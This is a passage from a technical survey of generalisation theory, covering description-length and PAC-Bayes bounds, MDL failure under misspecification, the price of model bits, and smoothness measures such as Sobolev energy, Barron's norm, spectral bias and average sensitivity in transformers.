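Yang and colleagues then put this length into the PAC-MDL bound, but the resulting bound is vacuous whatever the regret. Their description must also name the examples in the training set, because the code for the weights depends on them. Naming them takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Only one split of the pool lets a given network get every training example right and every test example wrong, so the probability of this result is one divided by the number of possible splits. Their code gives the description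 a weight no larger than that, even before multiplying by δ, so the bound can't rule out a test error of 100 per cent. Allowing some training errors doesn't help, and the PAC-Bayes version for stochastic training has the same problem. Even a repaired version would cover only a fixed, finite test set, and Yang and colleagues leave the extension to risk as an open problem.

Their experiment is more encouraging. They trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 27 combinations of architecture, weight decay and batch size with several random seeds and samples. Among networks with training accuracy above 85 per cent, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in errors. An estimate of the mutual information between the training set and the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. A combined measure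 that also used the networks' internal representations had higher correlations, 0.84 and 0.72, but still below regret's. Regret also tracked the gap closely among 99 networks on CIFAR-100, except for three that fitted their training data badly and had negative regret.

A correlation doesn't bound the error, since it would be the same if every network's gap were half as large. Regret also has an advantage in this comparison, because a prequential code tests each network on labels it hasn't yet seen. The result therefore shows that performance on new examples during training predicts performance on new examples afterwards. This is useful for comparing networks without a separate test set, but it is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

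### A bit of model against a bit of data

In the previous section, MDL and the Occam bound favoured different rules for the same 60,000 labels because they penalise a training error by different amounts.

Recording which labels a rule gets wrong takes about H(p) bits per label, where p is its error rate and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At an error rate of 10 per cent, removing one error saves about 3.2 bits, so MDL allows up to 3.2 extra bits of description to remove it. The Occam bound for a 1,000-bit rule allows only 0.44 extra bits. With 6 million examples, the limit under MDL is still 3.2 bits, but the limit under the Occam bound falls to 0.044.

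*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) identifies the same difference between the marginal likelihood and PAC-Bayes. The marginal likelihood adds KL(Q‖P) to the total log loss, or KL(Q‖P)/n to the average, whereas McAllester's bound adds roughly the square root of KL(Q‖P)/(2n). The square-root term is much larger than KL(Q‖P)/n when KL(Q‖P) is small compared with n.

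The heavier penalty is needed because a function can fit the training data well by chance. Among 2^L functions with the same risk, the luckiest can make about √(nL) fewer training errors than expected. Each extra bit of description therefore has to remove several errors before the improvement is good evidence of lower risk.

### An example in which more data does not help

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem where the lighter penalty hurts learning however much data there is. It has one good classifier with a risk of 0.2 and an infinite list of bad ones, each with a risk of 0.3. Each classifier uses a different feature of the input. Sixty per cent of examples are "hard", and on these each bad classifier is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On the other examples, all the bad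 classifiers are right.

With 10,000 training examples, about 6,000 are hard. A given bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2^(−6,000), so the learner can expect to find one that does among the first 2^6,000 or so. If the code gives the kth classifier about log₂ k bits, naming this one takes about 6,000 bits, and there are no errors to record. The good classifier takes very few bits to name, but it makes about 2,000 errors, and recording them takes about 7,220 bits. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier. With a million examples, the totals are about 600,000 and 722,000 bits, so MDL still selects a bad classifier.

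If the good classifier has risk μ, the construction works for bad classifiers with any risk below H(μ)/2. The difference between the two risks can be largest at μ = 0.2, where it approaches about 0.161. Bayesian inference also fails. If the bad classifiers are wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples, even a vote weighted by the posterior has a risk nearly as high as a single bad classifier's, or higher. Grünwald and Langford prove that the Bayesian error rate, averaged over the sequence of predictions, can't exceed H(μ) in the long run. For μ = 0.2 this limit is 0.72, which is too high to rule out the failure.

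A learner that minimises the Occam bound avoids the problem. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for a 6,000-bit name is about 0.46, so the lucky classifier has a worse bound than the good one, whose bound is its 20 per cent training error plus a small penalty. Grünwald and Langford prove that this learner's risk always approaches the lowest available.

The failure depends on the model being wrong. MDL here turns a classifier into a code for labels by assuming that the classifier errs at the same rate on every input. In the example, no classifier combined with a constant error rate describes the true distribution, because the bad classifiers' features indicate which examples are easy. If one did, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins would guarantee that the Bayesian posterior settled on it. Barron and Cover's guarantee doesn't rule out the failure, because their index of resolvability stays above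 zero when every candidate is some distance from the true distribution.

This problem can matter in practice, because real classifiers often make more errors on some inputs than on others, which violates the assumption of a constant error rate. Grünwald and Langford also give a version in which the good classifier is the best possible one, and the only mistake is to assume that its errors are spread evenly. However, their proof needs infinitely many classifiers with largely unrelated errors, and a class with finite VC dimension doesn't have the problem. A prior that gives less weight to later classifiers also reduces the damage. If the kth name takes 2 log₂ k bits instead of log₂ k, the failure requires the bad classifiers' risk to be below H(μ)/4, which rules out the example above but still allows a failure when μ is 0.1. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesian methods have mostly used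 this conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, while their own classifiers have only two outputs.

### The shortest program that fits noisy labels

Grünwald and Langford's list of classifiers is artificial, but overfitting also occurs with an ordinary programming language. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) studied a learner that returns the shortest program with no training errors. Suppose a short rule determines the correct labels, and noise then flips each label with probability 0.1.

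A program can fit the data by storing the rule with a list of exceptions. It would predict about as well as the rule alone, since new inputs would almost never match an exception. But the list has to identify the inputs, so 6,000 exceptions among 60,000 examples would take 192,000 bits at 32 bits each.

A shorter program uses a seeded pseudorandom function that flips the rule's answer on about 10 per cent of inputs. A given seed flips exactly the right training labels with probability about 2^(−nH(0.1)), so one of roughly 2^(nH(0.1)) seeds should work. Specifying that seed takes about 28,000 bits. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable function exists. Their program finds it by trying all possible functions in order, so the search code is short, but running it would take impractically long.

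On new inputs, the pseudorandom flips are independent of the noise. The shortest program errs when exactly one of the two flips the label, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Manoj and Srebro prove that its risk approaches this value. The rule alone errs on 10 per cent, so the longer program, with its list of exceptions, predicts better.

They also limit the damage for any kind of noise. If some program has risk R*, the shortest program that fits the data takes about nH(R*) bits plus smaller terms. Putting this length into the zero-error Occam bound, without the exponential approximation, limits the learner's risk in the long run to

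1 − 2^(−H(R*)).

For R* = 0.1 this is 0.278. It is below one half whenever R* is, so the learner still does better than guessing. Researchers call this "tempered" overfitting. In "benign" overfitting, the harm from fitting the noise disappears as the sample grows, and in "catastrophic" overfitting, the predictions may become no better than guessing.

Ordinary MDL allows a function to misfit some labels, but it barely penalizes fitting all of them. Recording the rule's errors separately also takes about nH(0.1) bits, so moving this record from the description of the data into the function leaves the total description length almost unchanged, although it nearly doubles the risk.

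### Charging more for the model

The remedy is to make each bit of model cost more than a bit of data. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analysed a learner that minimises

β L(f) + L(data | f),

where β is the price of one bit of description. Ordinary MDL has β = 1, and the interpolating learner corresponds to β close to zero.

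To see what β does, consider a large supply of functions with risk q whose errors are independent. One of them errs on only a fraction p of the training examples with probability of about 2^(−n kl(p‖q)), with kl measured in bits. Naming such a lucky function therefore takes about n kl(p‖q) bits. If the best function has a short name and risk R*, the learner will choose a lucky function instead whenever

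β kl(p‖q) + H(p) < H(R*)

for some p. When β is at most 1, the cheapest choice is p = 0, and the learner can end up with any risk q below 1 − 2^(−H(R*)/β). When β is above 1, it is cheaper to leave some errors in place, and the largest q is lower. Zhu and Srebro prove that this is exactly the worst case in the long run, over all priors and data distributions. The table gives the limits from their formulas.

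| Price of a model bit, β | Worst risk when R* = 0.1 | Worst risk when R* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.478 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.212 |

With β = 2, the learner would avoid the bad classifiers in the earlier example, because their risk of 0.3 is above the limit of 0.269, but it could still choose others with a risk of 0.25. No fixed β removes the excess risk completely, so β has to grow with the number of examples, n. Zhu and Srebro prove that the learner approaches the best risk if β grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. If β is more than about ten times n, the learner may ignore the data and do little better than guessing.

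When the competitor is a function of L bits, their bound is lowest at about β = √(n/(L + log₂ n)). With L = 1,000 and n = 60,000, this is 7.7. In the earlier comparison, MDL weighted each error at 3.2 bits and the Occam bound at 0.44 bits. These weights differ by a factor of 7.2, so both calculations give nearly the same correction.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, obtained the same worst-case limits for continuous priors and random predictors, replacing L(f) with KL(Q‖P) and using the entropy of Q's average training error for the data term. With β = 1, their learner is equivalent to estimating the noise level from the data and then applying Bayes' rule. Other values of β correspond to a prior over noise levels that changes with the sample size n. For β above 1, this prior favours a noise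 level of one half, at which the labels are pure noise, over zero noise by a factor of 2^(n(1 − 1/β)), which grows with n. A prior that doesn't depend on the sample size eventually behaves like β = 1. They also prove that the same failures can occur with the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over noise levels instead of estimating one, but leave open whether raising β prevents them in that case.

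Dividing the sum by β shows that this remedy amounts to using a smaller learning rate, η = 1/β, on the data term. Changing λ from n to √n had the same effect in the bound for log loss. The remedy slows learning when the caution is unnecessary. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule predicts every label correctly and the two labels are equally common. The rule's sum falls below that of guessing after about 1,000 examples with β = 1, but only after about a million with β = √n, which is a natural choice when L is unknown.

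The best learning rate therefore depends on how noisy the problem is and on whether the model describes the noise correctly, neither of which is usually known in advance. Grünwald and Mehta recommend learning the rate from the data, for example with Grünwald's "safe Bayes" algorithm. They also show that a learner that only minimises empirical risk can reach the best convergence rates without being given η, whereas Bayesian and penalised learners have to be tuned to it.

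## How do smoothness and variance measure the difficulty of a target function?

Description length and KL divergence measure how much information it takes to specify a function. Statisticians who fit curves to data usually measure how quickly the target's output changes with its input instead. If the output changes slowly, the learner can also use each example to predict the output at nearby inputs, so it needs fewer examples. Variance is a cruder measure because it captures how widely the target's values spread but ignores where they change.

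These measures describe the target function, which the learner never sees in full. A few hundred examples can't rule out a narrow spike between two of them. The error rates in this section therefore hold only if the target is as smooth as the designer assumed, whereas the PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds hold for any target.

### The variance of the target

Suppose that the labels are numbers and the loss is squared error. The variance of a target f over random inputs X is

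Var(f) = E[(f(X) − E[f(X)])²].

A learner that always predicts the constant c has an expected squared error of Var(f) + (c − E[f(X)])². The variance is therefore the error of the best constant guess, and a learner whose error isn't lower than the variance predicts no better than one that ignores the input.

We can learn little else about a function's difficulty from its variance. Take the sine wave f(x) = sin(2πkx), with x uniform between 0 and 1 and k a positive whole number. Its mean is 0 and its square averages ½, so its variance is ½ for every k. The variance is therefore the same for k = 1000 as for k = 1, although a learner that didn't know the formula would need far more examples to learn the function with k = 1000.

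Label noise and the variance of an estimator are both different from the variance of the target function. Suppose each label of the sine wave includes label noise, a random measurement error with variance 0.01. Even the true function then has an expected squared error of 0.01 on these labels. The variance of an estimator is how much a learner's prediction changes from one training set to another. If the learner always predicts the average of its 100 training labels, this variance is 0.51/100, or 0.0051. The learner's expected squared error on a new label is the sum of the sine wave's variance, the label noise and the estimator's variance, 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.0051, and more data would reduce only the last term.

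### Measures of smoothness

For a function of one variable, the common measures are:

- The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|, or the steepest slope.
- The Sobolev energy is ∫ f′(x)² dx, the squared slope added up over the domain.
- The total variation is ∫ |f′(x)| dx, the total distance that the output moves up and down.
- The variation of the slope is ∫ |f″(x)| dx, the total amount of bending.
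- Barron's Fourier norm is ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω. It treats f as a mixture of waves and adds up their sizes |f̂(ω)|, each multiplied by its frequency ω.
- A kernel norm depends on a kernel, a function chosen in advance that measures the similarity of two inputs. The kernel determines a set of basic patterns φⱼ, called eigenfunctions, and a weight μⱼ for each, called an eigenvalue. If f = Σ aⱼφⱼ, its squared norm is Σ aⱼ²/μⱼ, so patterns with small eigenvalues are expensive.

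The slope of the sine wave is 2πk cos(2πkx). The Sobolev energy is the average squared slope, which is (2πk)²/2 = 2π²k². The table gives the other values, using a kernel whose eigenvalue for k waves is e^(−k).

| Measure | What it needs besides f | One wave | Ten waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The distribution of inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz constant | A distance between inputs | 6.3 | 63 |
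| Total variation | The order of the inputs | 4 | 40 |
| Sobolev energy | A scale for the inputs | 19.7 | 1,974 |
| Variation of the slope | A scale for the inputs | 25 | 2,513 |
| Barron's norm | A scale, and an extension of f beyond its domain | 6.3 | 63 |
| Squared kernel norm | A kernel | 1.4 | 11,013 |

If the eigenvalues were 1/(2πk)² instead, the squared kernel norm of the sine wave would equal its Sobolev energy. Choosing a kernel therefore means making an assumption about the target, much like choosing a prior or a code.

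A function that repeats with period 1 is a constant plus a sum of sine waves. Its variance is the sum of half the squared amplitude of each wave. Its Sobolev energy is the same sum with each term multiplied by (2πk)², where k is the wave's frequency. So the variance measures how much there is to learn beyond a constant, while the energy also depends on how much of that variance is at high frequencies.

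### How smoothness limits error

Suppose that the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, the labels are noisy and the target has s bounded derivatives. A learner can divide the cube into small cubes with sides of length h and fit a separate polynomial of degree s − 1 in each. By Taylor's theorem, a polynomial can follow the target to within about hˢ, which gives a squared error of h^(2s). But each small cube contains only about nhᵈ examples, so the noise gives the fitted polynomial an estimator variance of about 1/(nhᵈ). Ignoring constants, the total error is

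h^(2s) + 1/(nhᵈ).

Smaller cubes reduce the first term but increase the second. The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of about

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that no method has a better rate for all such targets. (Stone's theorem concerns the error before squaring, so its exponent is half as large.)

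With two derivatives, the exponent is 0.8 in one dimension and about 0.04 in 100 dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many in 100 dimensions. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. It happens because the learner needs examples in each small cube, and halving the side of the cubes in 100 dimensions multiplies their number by 2¹⁰⁰.

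The error falls faster when the target function has more bounded derivatives. If the number of derivatives s is half the dimension d, the exponent is ½ in any dimension, but in 100 dimensions this requires assuming 50 bounded derivatives.

### Barron's norm and the curse of dimensionality

Andrew Barron, who proved the two-part-code theorem with Cover, found a class of functions for which the exponent doesn't depend on the dimension. In several dimensions, the frequency ω in Barron's norm is a vector, and |ω| is its length. Write C for the norm of the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal units, whose outputs move between two levels as a weighted sum of the inputs grows. For inputs within distance r of the origin, some such network has a squared error of at most

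(2rC)²/m.

The proof uses random sampling. Each wave in the Fourier representation varies along a single direction, so sigmoidal units that vary along the same direction can be combined to reproduce it. The target is therefore an average over infinitely many units. If we draw m of them at random with the right probabilities, the squared error of their average is, on average, 1/m times the variance of a single draw. At least one set of m units must have an error no larger than this.

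With r = 1 and C = 10, a network of 40,000 units can reach a squared error of 0.01 in any number of dimensions. Polynomials and splines combine functions that are fixed in advance, and Barron proved that the worst error of such methods over the class falls no faster than m^(−2/d). In 100 dimensions, that factor is still 0.81 when m is 40,000. Neural networks avoid this limit because training can adjust each unit to the directions in which the target varies.

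A learner also has to estimate the weights from data. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, bounded the total error by a constant times

C²/m + (md/n) ln n.

The best m is about C√(n/(d ln n)), which gives an error of order C√((d/n) ln n). Four times as many examples therefore roughly halve the error bound, whether d is 1 or 100. The learner can choose m without knowing C, by minimising the training error plus a multiple of the network's description length. Barron uses the index of resolvability to prove that this works. The smoothness of the target determines how large a network the learner needs, and fitting that network takes more data the longer its description is.

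Barron's result is consistent with Stone's theorem because it covers a different class of functions. The wave sin(a·x), which varies along only one direction, has C = |a| regardless of the number of inputs. For other functions, C can grow exponentially with the dimension. If the target is a product of 100 one-variable functions and the Fourier magnitudes of each add up to 1.1, C is 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 14,000) times the average frequency. Barron also knew of no algorithm that provably finds an accurate network in polynomial time.

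The norm may amount to a hidden smoothness assumption. Barron showed that C is finite whenever all derivatives up to the first whole order above 1 + d/2 are square-integrable, which means 52 derivatives in 100 dimensions. With that many derivatives, Stone's exponent is also about ½. But the condition isn't necessary, and functions in the class may have only one derivative in the ordinary sense. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (2025) suggests that the class might still be subject to the curse under some nonstandard notion of smoothness, but leaves the question open. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) shows that deep networks can learn functions of this kind at the best possible worst-case rate.

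### What variation costs a neural network

For a network with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative inputs to zero, the variation of the slope is the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights needed to represent the function. The network's graph is made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. For a unit to change the slope by a, its incoming and outgoing weights must have a product of size |a|. Half the sum of their squares is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it is then |a|. Adding these values over all the bends gives the variation of the slope.

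Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, connected this measure to PAC-Bayes. They defined a target's complexity as minus the logarithm of the prior probability of all weights that compute it to within a squared error of ε². That probability is similar to the volume V(ε) in singular learning theory. Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ², weights whose squares add up to 2|a| have a density lower by a factor of e^(−|a|/σ²) than weights of zero. They proved that, under certain conditions, the complexity of a target with a single bend is proportional to |a|/σ². Their PAC-Bayes bound on the risk grows with the square root of the ratio of this complexity to n.

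For very small ε, complexity depends more on the number of bends than on their size. A target with c bends has a complexity between ((2c + 1)/5) ln(1/ε) and (2c + 1) ln(1/ε). A model that adds up 100 fixed polynomials has a complexity of 100 ln(1/ε) for every target it can represent, constant or highly variable, because all 100 weights must be set precisely. This could explain why networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than such linear models do. This explanation depends on the network being able to represent the target and on training sampling from a Bayesian posterior. The results on variation cover only one input dimension and one hidden layer. With more layers, a network can reuse one set of bends for every period of a repeating function, so counting the bends overstates the function's complexity.

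For functions of several inputs, *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the second derivative with a version based on the Radon transform, which integrates a function over flat slices of the input space. According to *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025), the resulting variation equals the smallest "path norm" of any one-hidden-layer ReLU network that computes the function on a bounded domain, ignoring any part that is a straight line or plane. The path norm multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path through the network and adds up the products.

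Bounds for deeper networks often use the Lipschitz constant of the learned function. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, so the product of these norms limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the product enters a PAC-Bayes bound. The product limits how far noise in the weights can move the output, so a small product helps in the same way as a flat minimum. But the product can greatly exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, have a product of 1,024, even if no input direction gets the full stretch in every layer.

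### Do networks learn smooth functions first?

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, a preference they named "spectral bias". It still did so when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, even though fitting the high frequencies first would have reduced the loss more. When they added random noise to the trained weights, the network's fit to the high frequencies deteriorated first.

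They then added waves to the labels of handwritten digits as noise. Low-frequency noise made predictions of the true labels worse. High-frequency noise did little harm at the best stopping point in training, because the network learned the true labels first and fitted most of the noise after that point.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explained the order of learning with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide networks. The error splits into the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each part shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simple network. With step size η, the fraction of error left in part j after t steps is

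(1 − 2ημⱼ)ᵗ.

If 2ημⱼ is 0.1, less than 0.003 per cent of the error remains after 100 steps, but if it is 0.001, about 90 per cent remains. Patterns that training learns slowly therefore add more to the kernel norm than equally large patterns that it learns quickly.

According to the analysis in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k is proportional to k², and the wave's Sobolev energy also grows with k². A wave of frequency 50 would therefore take 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5. The paper also found an exception to the rule that smooth functions are easy to learn. Two-layer networks whose units have no bias, or constant term, can't learn certain low, odd frequencies.

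Later work found the low-to-high order in many settings. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that it also appears with training methods other than gradient descent and makes targets with a wide range of frequencies hard to learn. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), smooth activations such as tanh strengthen the bias toward low frequencies, while ReLUs weaken it because they allow kinks.

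*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that training very deep networks favours the main patterns of variation in the dataset, as the network's input features represent it, rather than low frequencies as such. These patterns are often low-frequency, but when the features were centred on another frequency, the network learned frequencies near that one before the lower ones. Smoothness therefore predicts the order of learning only when the kernel and the data favour smooth patterns.

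Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes which improved image classifiers' test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A single number for the whole domain, such as the Sobolev energy, would not capture this difference. Most of these experiments measure training time rather than the number of examples needed, so they don't directly test rates like Stone's.

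### Average sensitivity

We can measure the smoothness of a function f of n bits, which has no slope, by how often flipping one bit changes its output. Let s(x) be the number of bits of x whose flip changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean of s(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. The table compares three functions of 101 bits whose outputs are +1 or −1.

| Function | Variance | Average sensitivity | Inputs that no single flip affects |
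|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | 1 | 101 | None |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | 1 | 8.0 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | None |

Average sensitivity is the counterpart of Sobolev energy for functions of bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constant term, and its average sensitivity is the same sum with each squared weight multiplied by the number of bits in its subset. Hahn and Rofin therefore compare a preference for low sensitivity to spectral bias in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). They wanted to explain the evidence for such a preference that *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) presented.

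In a transformer, attention averages over the input, so flipping one of n bits usually changes a later activation by only about 1/n. The network has to amplify this small change to compute parity. Layer normalisation can do this by dividing activations by their spread when the spread is tiny, but small changes to the weights disrupt the amplification. For long inputs and wide networks with outputs of ±1, Hahn and Rofin prove that even a tiny random change to the weights produces a mean squared change in the output of at least about the average sensitivity divided by n. This ratio is 1 for parity, the same as the mean squared error of the best constant guess. It approaches zero for majority and the first bit, so the theorem predicts no difficulty for them.

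They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs grew longer, while those for majority and the first bit were orders of magnitude less fragile and changed little with length. When they trained transformers on part of the truth table of random 10-bit functions, the networks filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the real ones. When a transformer could write down the running parity after each bit, the fragility stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step then depended on few values. Their theorem describes the loss around a solution but not how training reaches one, and some of their runs learned parity on 25 bits.

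*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer on inputs of length n grows no faster than √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Parity's average sensitivity grows as n, so one layer can't compute it on long inputs. Two layers can, and the paper gives a four-layer construction that avoids the unrealistic assumptions of earlier ones. Deeper transformers can therefore represent parity, but have difficulty learning the right weights.

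Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that average sensitivity can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. They prove that if a transformer is wide enough for its depth, random weights almost surely give a function that, once inputs are long enough, has many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. A random transformer will therefore almost surely fail to compute either function on sufficiently long inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out majority, which has a higher average sensitivity than the first-bit function but has many such inputs.

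In their experiments, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training. Transformers learned majority reliably but failed to reproduce parity's sensitivity. They also learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths, which is consistent with the theorem because it applies only beyond some unspecified input length.

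## Which functions are simple by one measure and complex by another?

Description length and smoothness can rank the same functions in opposite orders. A function with a short formula may change very quickly, while one that changes slowly may need a very long description. The two measures agree when the code or prior is designed to favor smooth functions.

### Sine waves

The formula sin(2πkx) has one free parameter, k. If the receiver already has the formula, the sender only has to send k, which takes 10 bits when k is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. Raising k from 1 to 1,000 adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) to the shortest description of k but multiplies the Sobolev energy by a million.

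This difference affects how many examples a learner needs. Suppose each label gives only the sign of the wave. By the zero-error Occam bound with δ = 0.05, a learner that considers only the 1,024 waves needs about 200 noiseless examples to guarantee a risk below 5 per cent. A learner that relies on smoothness copies the labels of nearby examples. With k = 1,000, the sign is constant only on stretches of 1/2,000 of the interval, and most of these contain none of the 200 examples, so this learner would do little better than guessing.

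A smooth function can also have a long description. A constant function has zero energy, but if its value has a million random decimal digits, describing it exactly takes 3.3 million bits. Six bits are enough to give a value between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, so a sensible comparison has to allow a small error.

### Functions of 100 bits

Functions that output +1 and −1 equally often all have a variance of 1, so variance doesn't distinguish between them. Every function in the table has a variance of 1 or very close to it. The random tables label each input by coin toss, and the figures for these functions are typical values.

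| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Description |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | Short formula |
| Majority (the first bit breaks ties) | 8 | Short formula |
| Random table of the first 16 bits | 8 | 65,536 bits |
| Parity of 50 chosen bits | 50 | 100 bits |
| Random table of all 100 bits | 50 | About 10³⁰ bits |
| Parity of all 100 bits | 100 | Short formula |

Majority and the random 16-bit table have the same average sensitivity, but the table is harder to learn. Its entries are independent of one another, so a learner can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. To get the error down to 5 per cent, the learner must see 90 per cent of the table, which takes about 150,000 random examples.

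Parity needs far fewer examples than a random table. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the 100 input bits, so specifying one takes 100 bits, and the Occam bound gives about 1,450 noiseless examples for a 5 per cent error. If all inputs are equally likely, 105 examples are enough. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong subset. After 105 examples, the probability that any wrong subset still fits them all is below 5 per cent. A random table of all 100 bits has the same average sensitivity as a parity of 50 bits, but no realistic number of examples is enough to learn it.

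### A smoothness class as a code

We can compare the measures fairly by asking how many bits it takes to describe a function to within a distance ε. An ε-cover of a class is a list of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one on the list. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes* (2020) defines the metric entropy of the class as the logarithm of the length of the shortest such list. With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits needed to identify a function on the list.

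A function on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at zero and has slopes between −L and L can be described to within ε using L/ε bits. The sender divides the interval into L/ε steps of width ε/L, so the function can rise or fall by at most ε within each step. The sender then approximates the function by a zigzag line that rises or falls by exactly ε in each step, always choosing the direction that ends closer to the function. This keeps the zigzag within ε of the function throughout, and each step needs one bit to give its direction.

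The sine wave's steepest slope is 2πk, so describing the wave to within 0.1 takes about 63 bits when k = 1 and 63,000 when k = 1,000. Smoothness measures how long a function's description is in a language for drawing curves, which has no symbol for a sine.

For functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed in the 1950s that the metric entropy grows as

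ε^(−d/s).

Polynomials fitted on small cubes, as in the previous section, reach this precision when the cubes have side ε^(1/s), and it takes ε^(−d/s) of them to fill the space. For functions with two derivatives (s = 2), halving ε multiplies the number of bits by 1.4 in one dimension and by 2⁵⁰ in 100 dimensions. *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces* (2024) calculates the exact constant in front of ε^(−d/s) for functions with limited Sobolev energy of any order. *Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (2025) also derives the next largest term in the number of bits.

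This code leads back to Stone's rate. In Barron and Cover's index of resolvability, a candidate contributes its description length divided by n, plus its KL divergence from the truth. When the label noise is normal, the divergence is proportional to the mean squared difference between the functions. Ignoring constants, the index is

ε² + ε^(−d/s)/n.

The two terms are equal when ε² = n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is the best possible squared error for the class. Counting bits and measuring smoothness therefore give the same error for the class as a whole. The two measures can still differ for individual functions, because some have much shorter descriptions in another code.

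### Smoothness as distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes replaces the list with a prior. A natural prior over curves is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The covariance between the values at two inputs is a kernel, so each Gaussian process has a kernel norm.

van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors*, review what happens when we add a fixed function f to a Gaussian process. The log ratio of the new density to the old one is U − ½‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm and U is a normal variable. Under the shifted distribution, U averages ‖f‖², which gives

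KL(Q‖P) = ½‖f‖².

This matches the earlier formula for Gaussian weights, with the kernel norm replacing the number of standard deviations the weights moved. If f has an infinite kernel norm, the shifted and original distributions do not overlap, and the divergence is infinite.

For Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero, the squared kernel norm is the Sobolev energy. Shifting the path by a sine wave with k cycles therefore gives a KL divergence from the prior of π²k² nats, which is 9.9 for one cycle, 987 for ten and 9.9 million for a thousand. If the prior instead gave equal weight to 1,024 sine waves, concentrating on any one of them would give a divergence of ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whatever its frequency.

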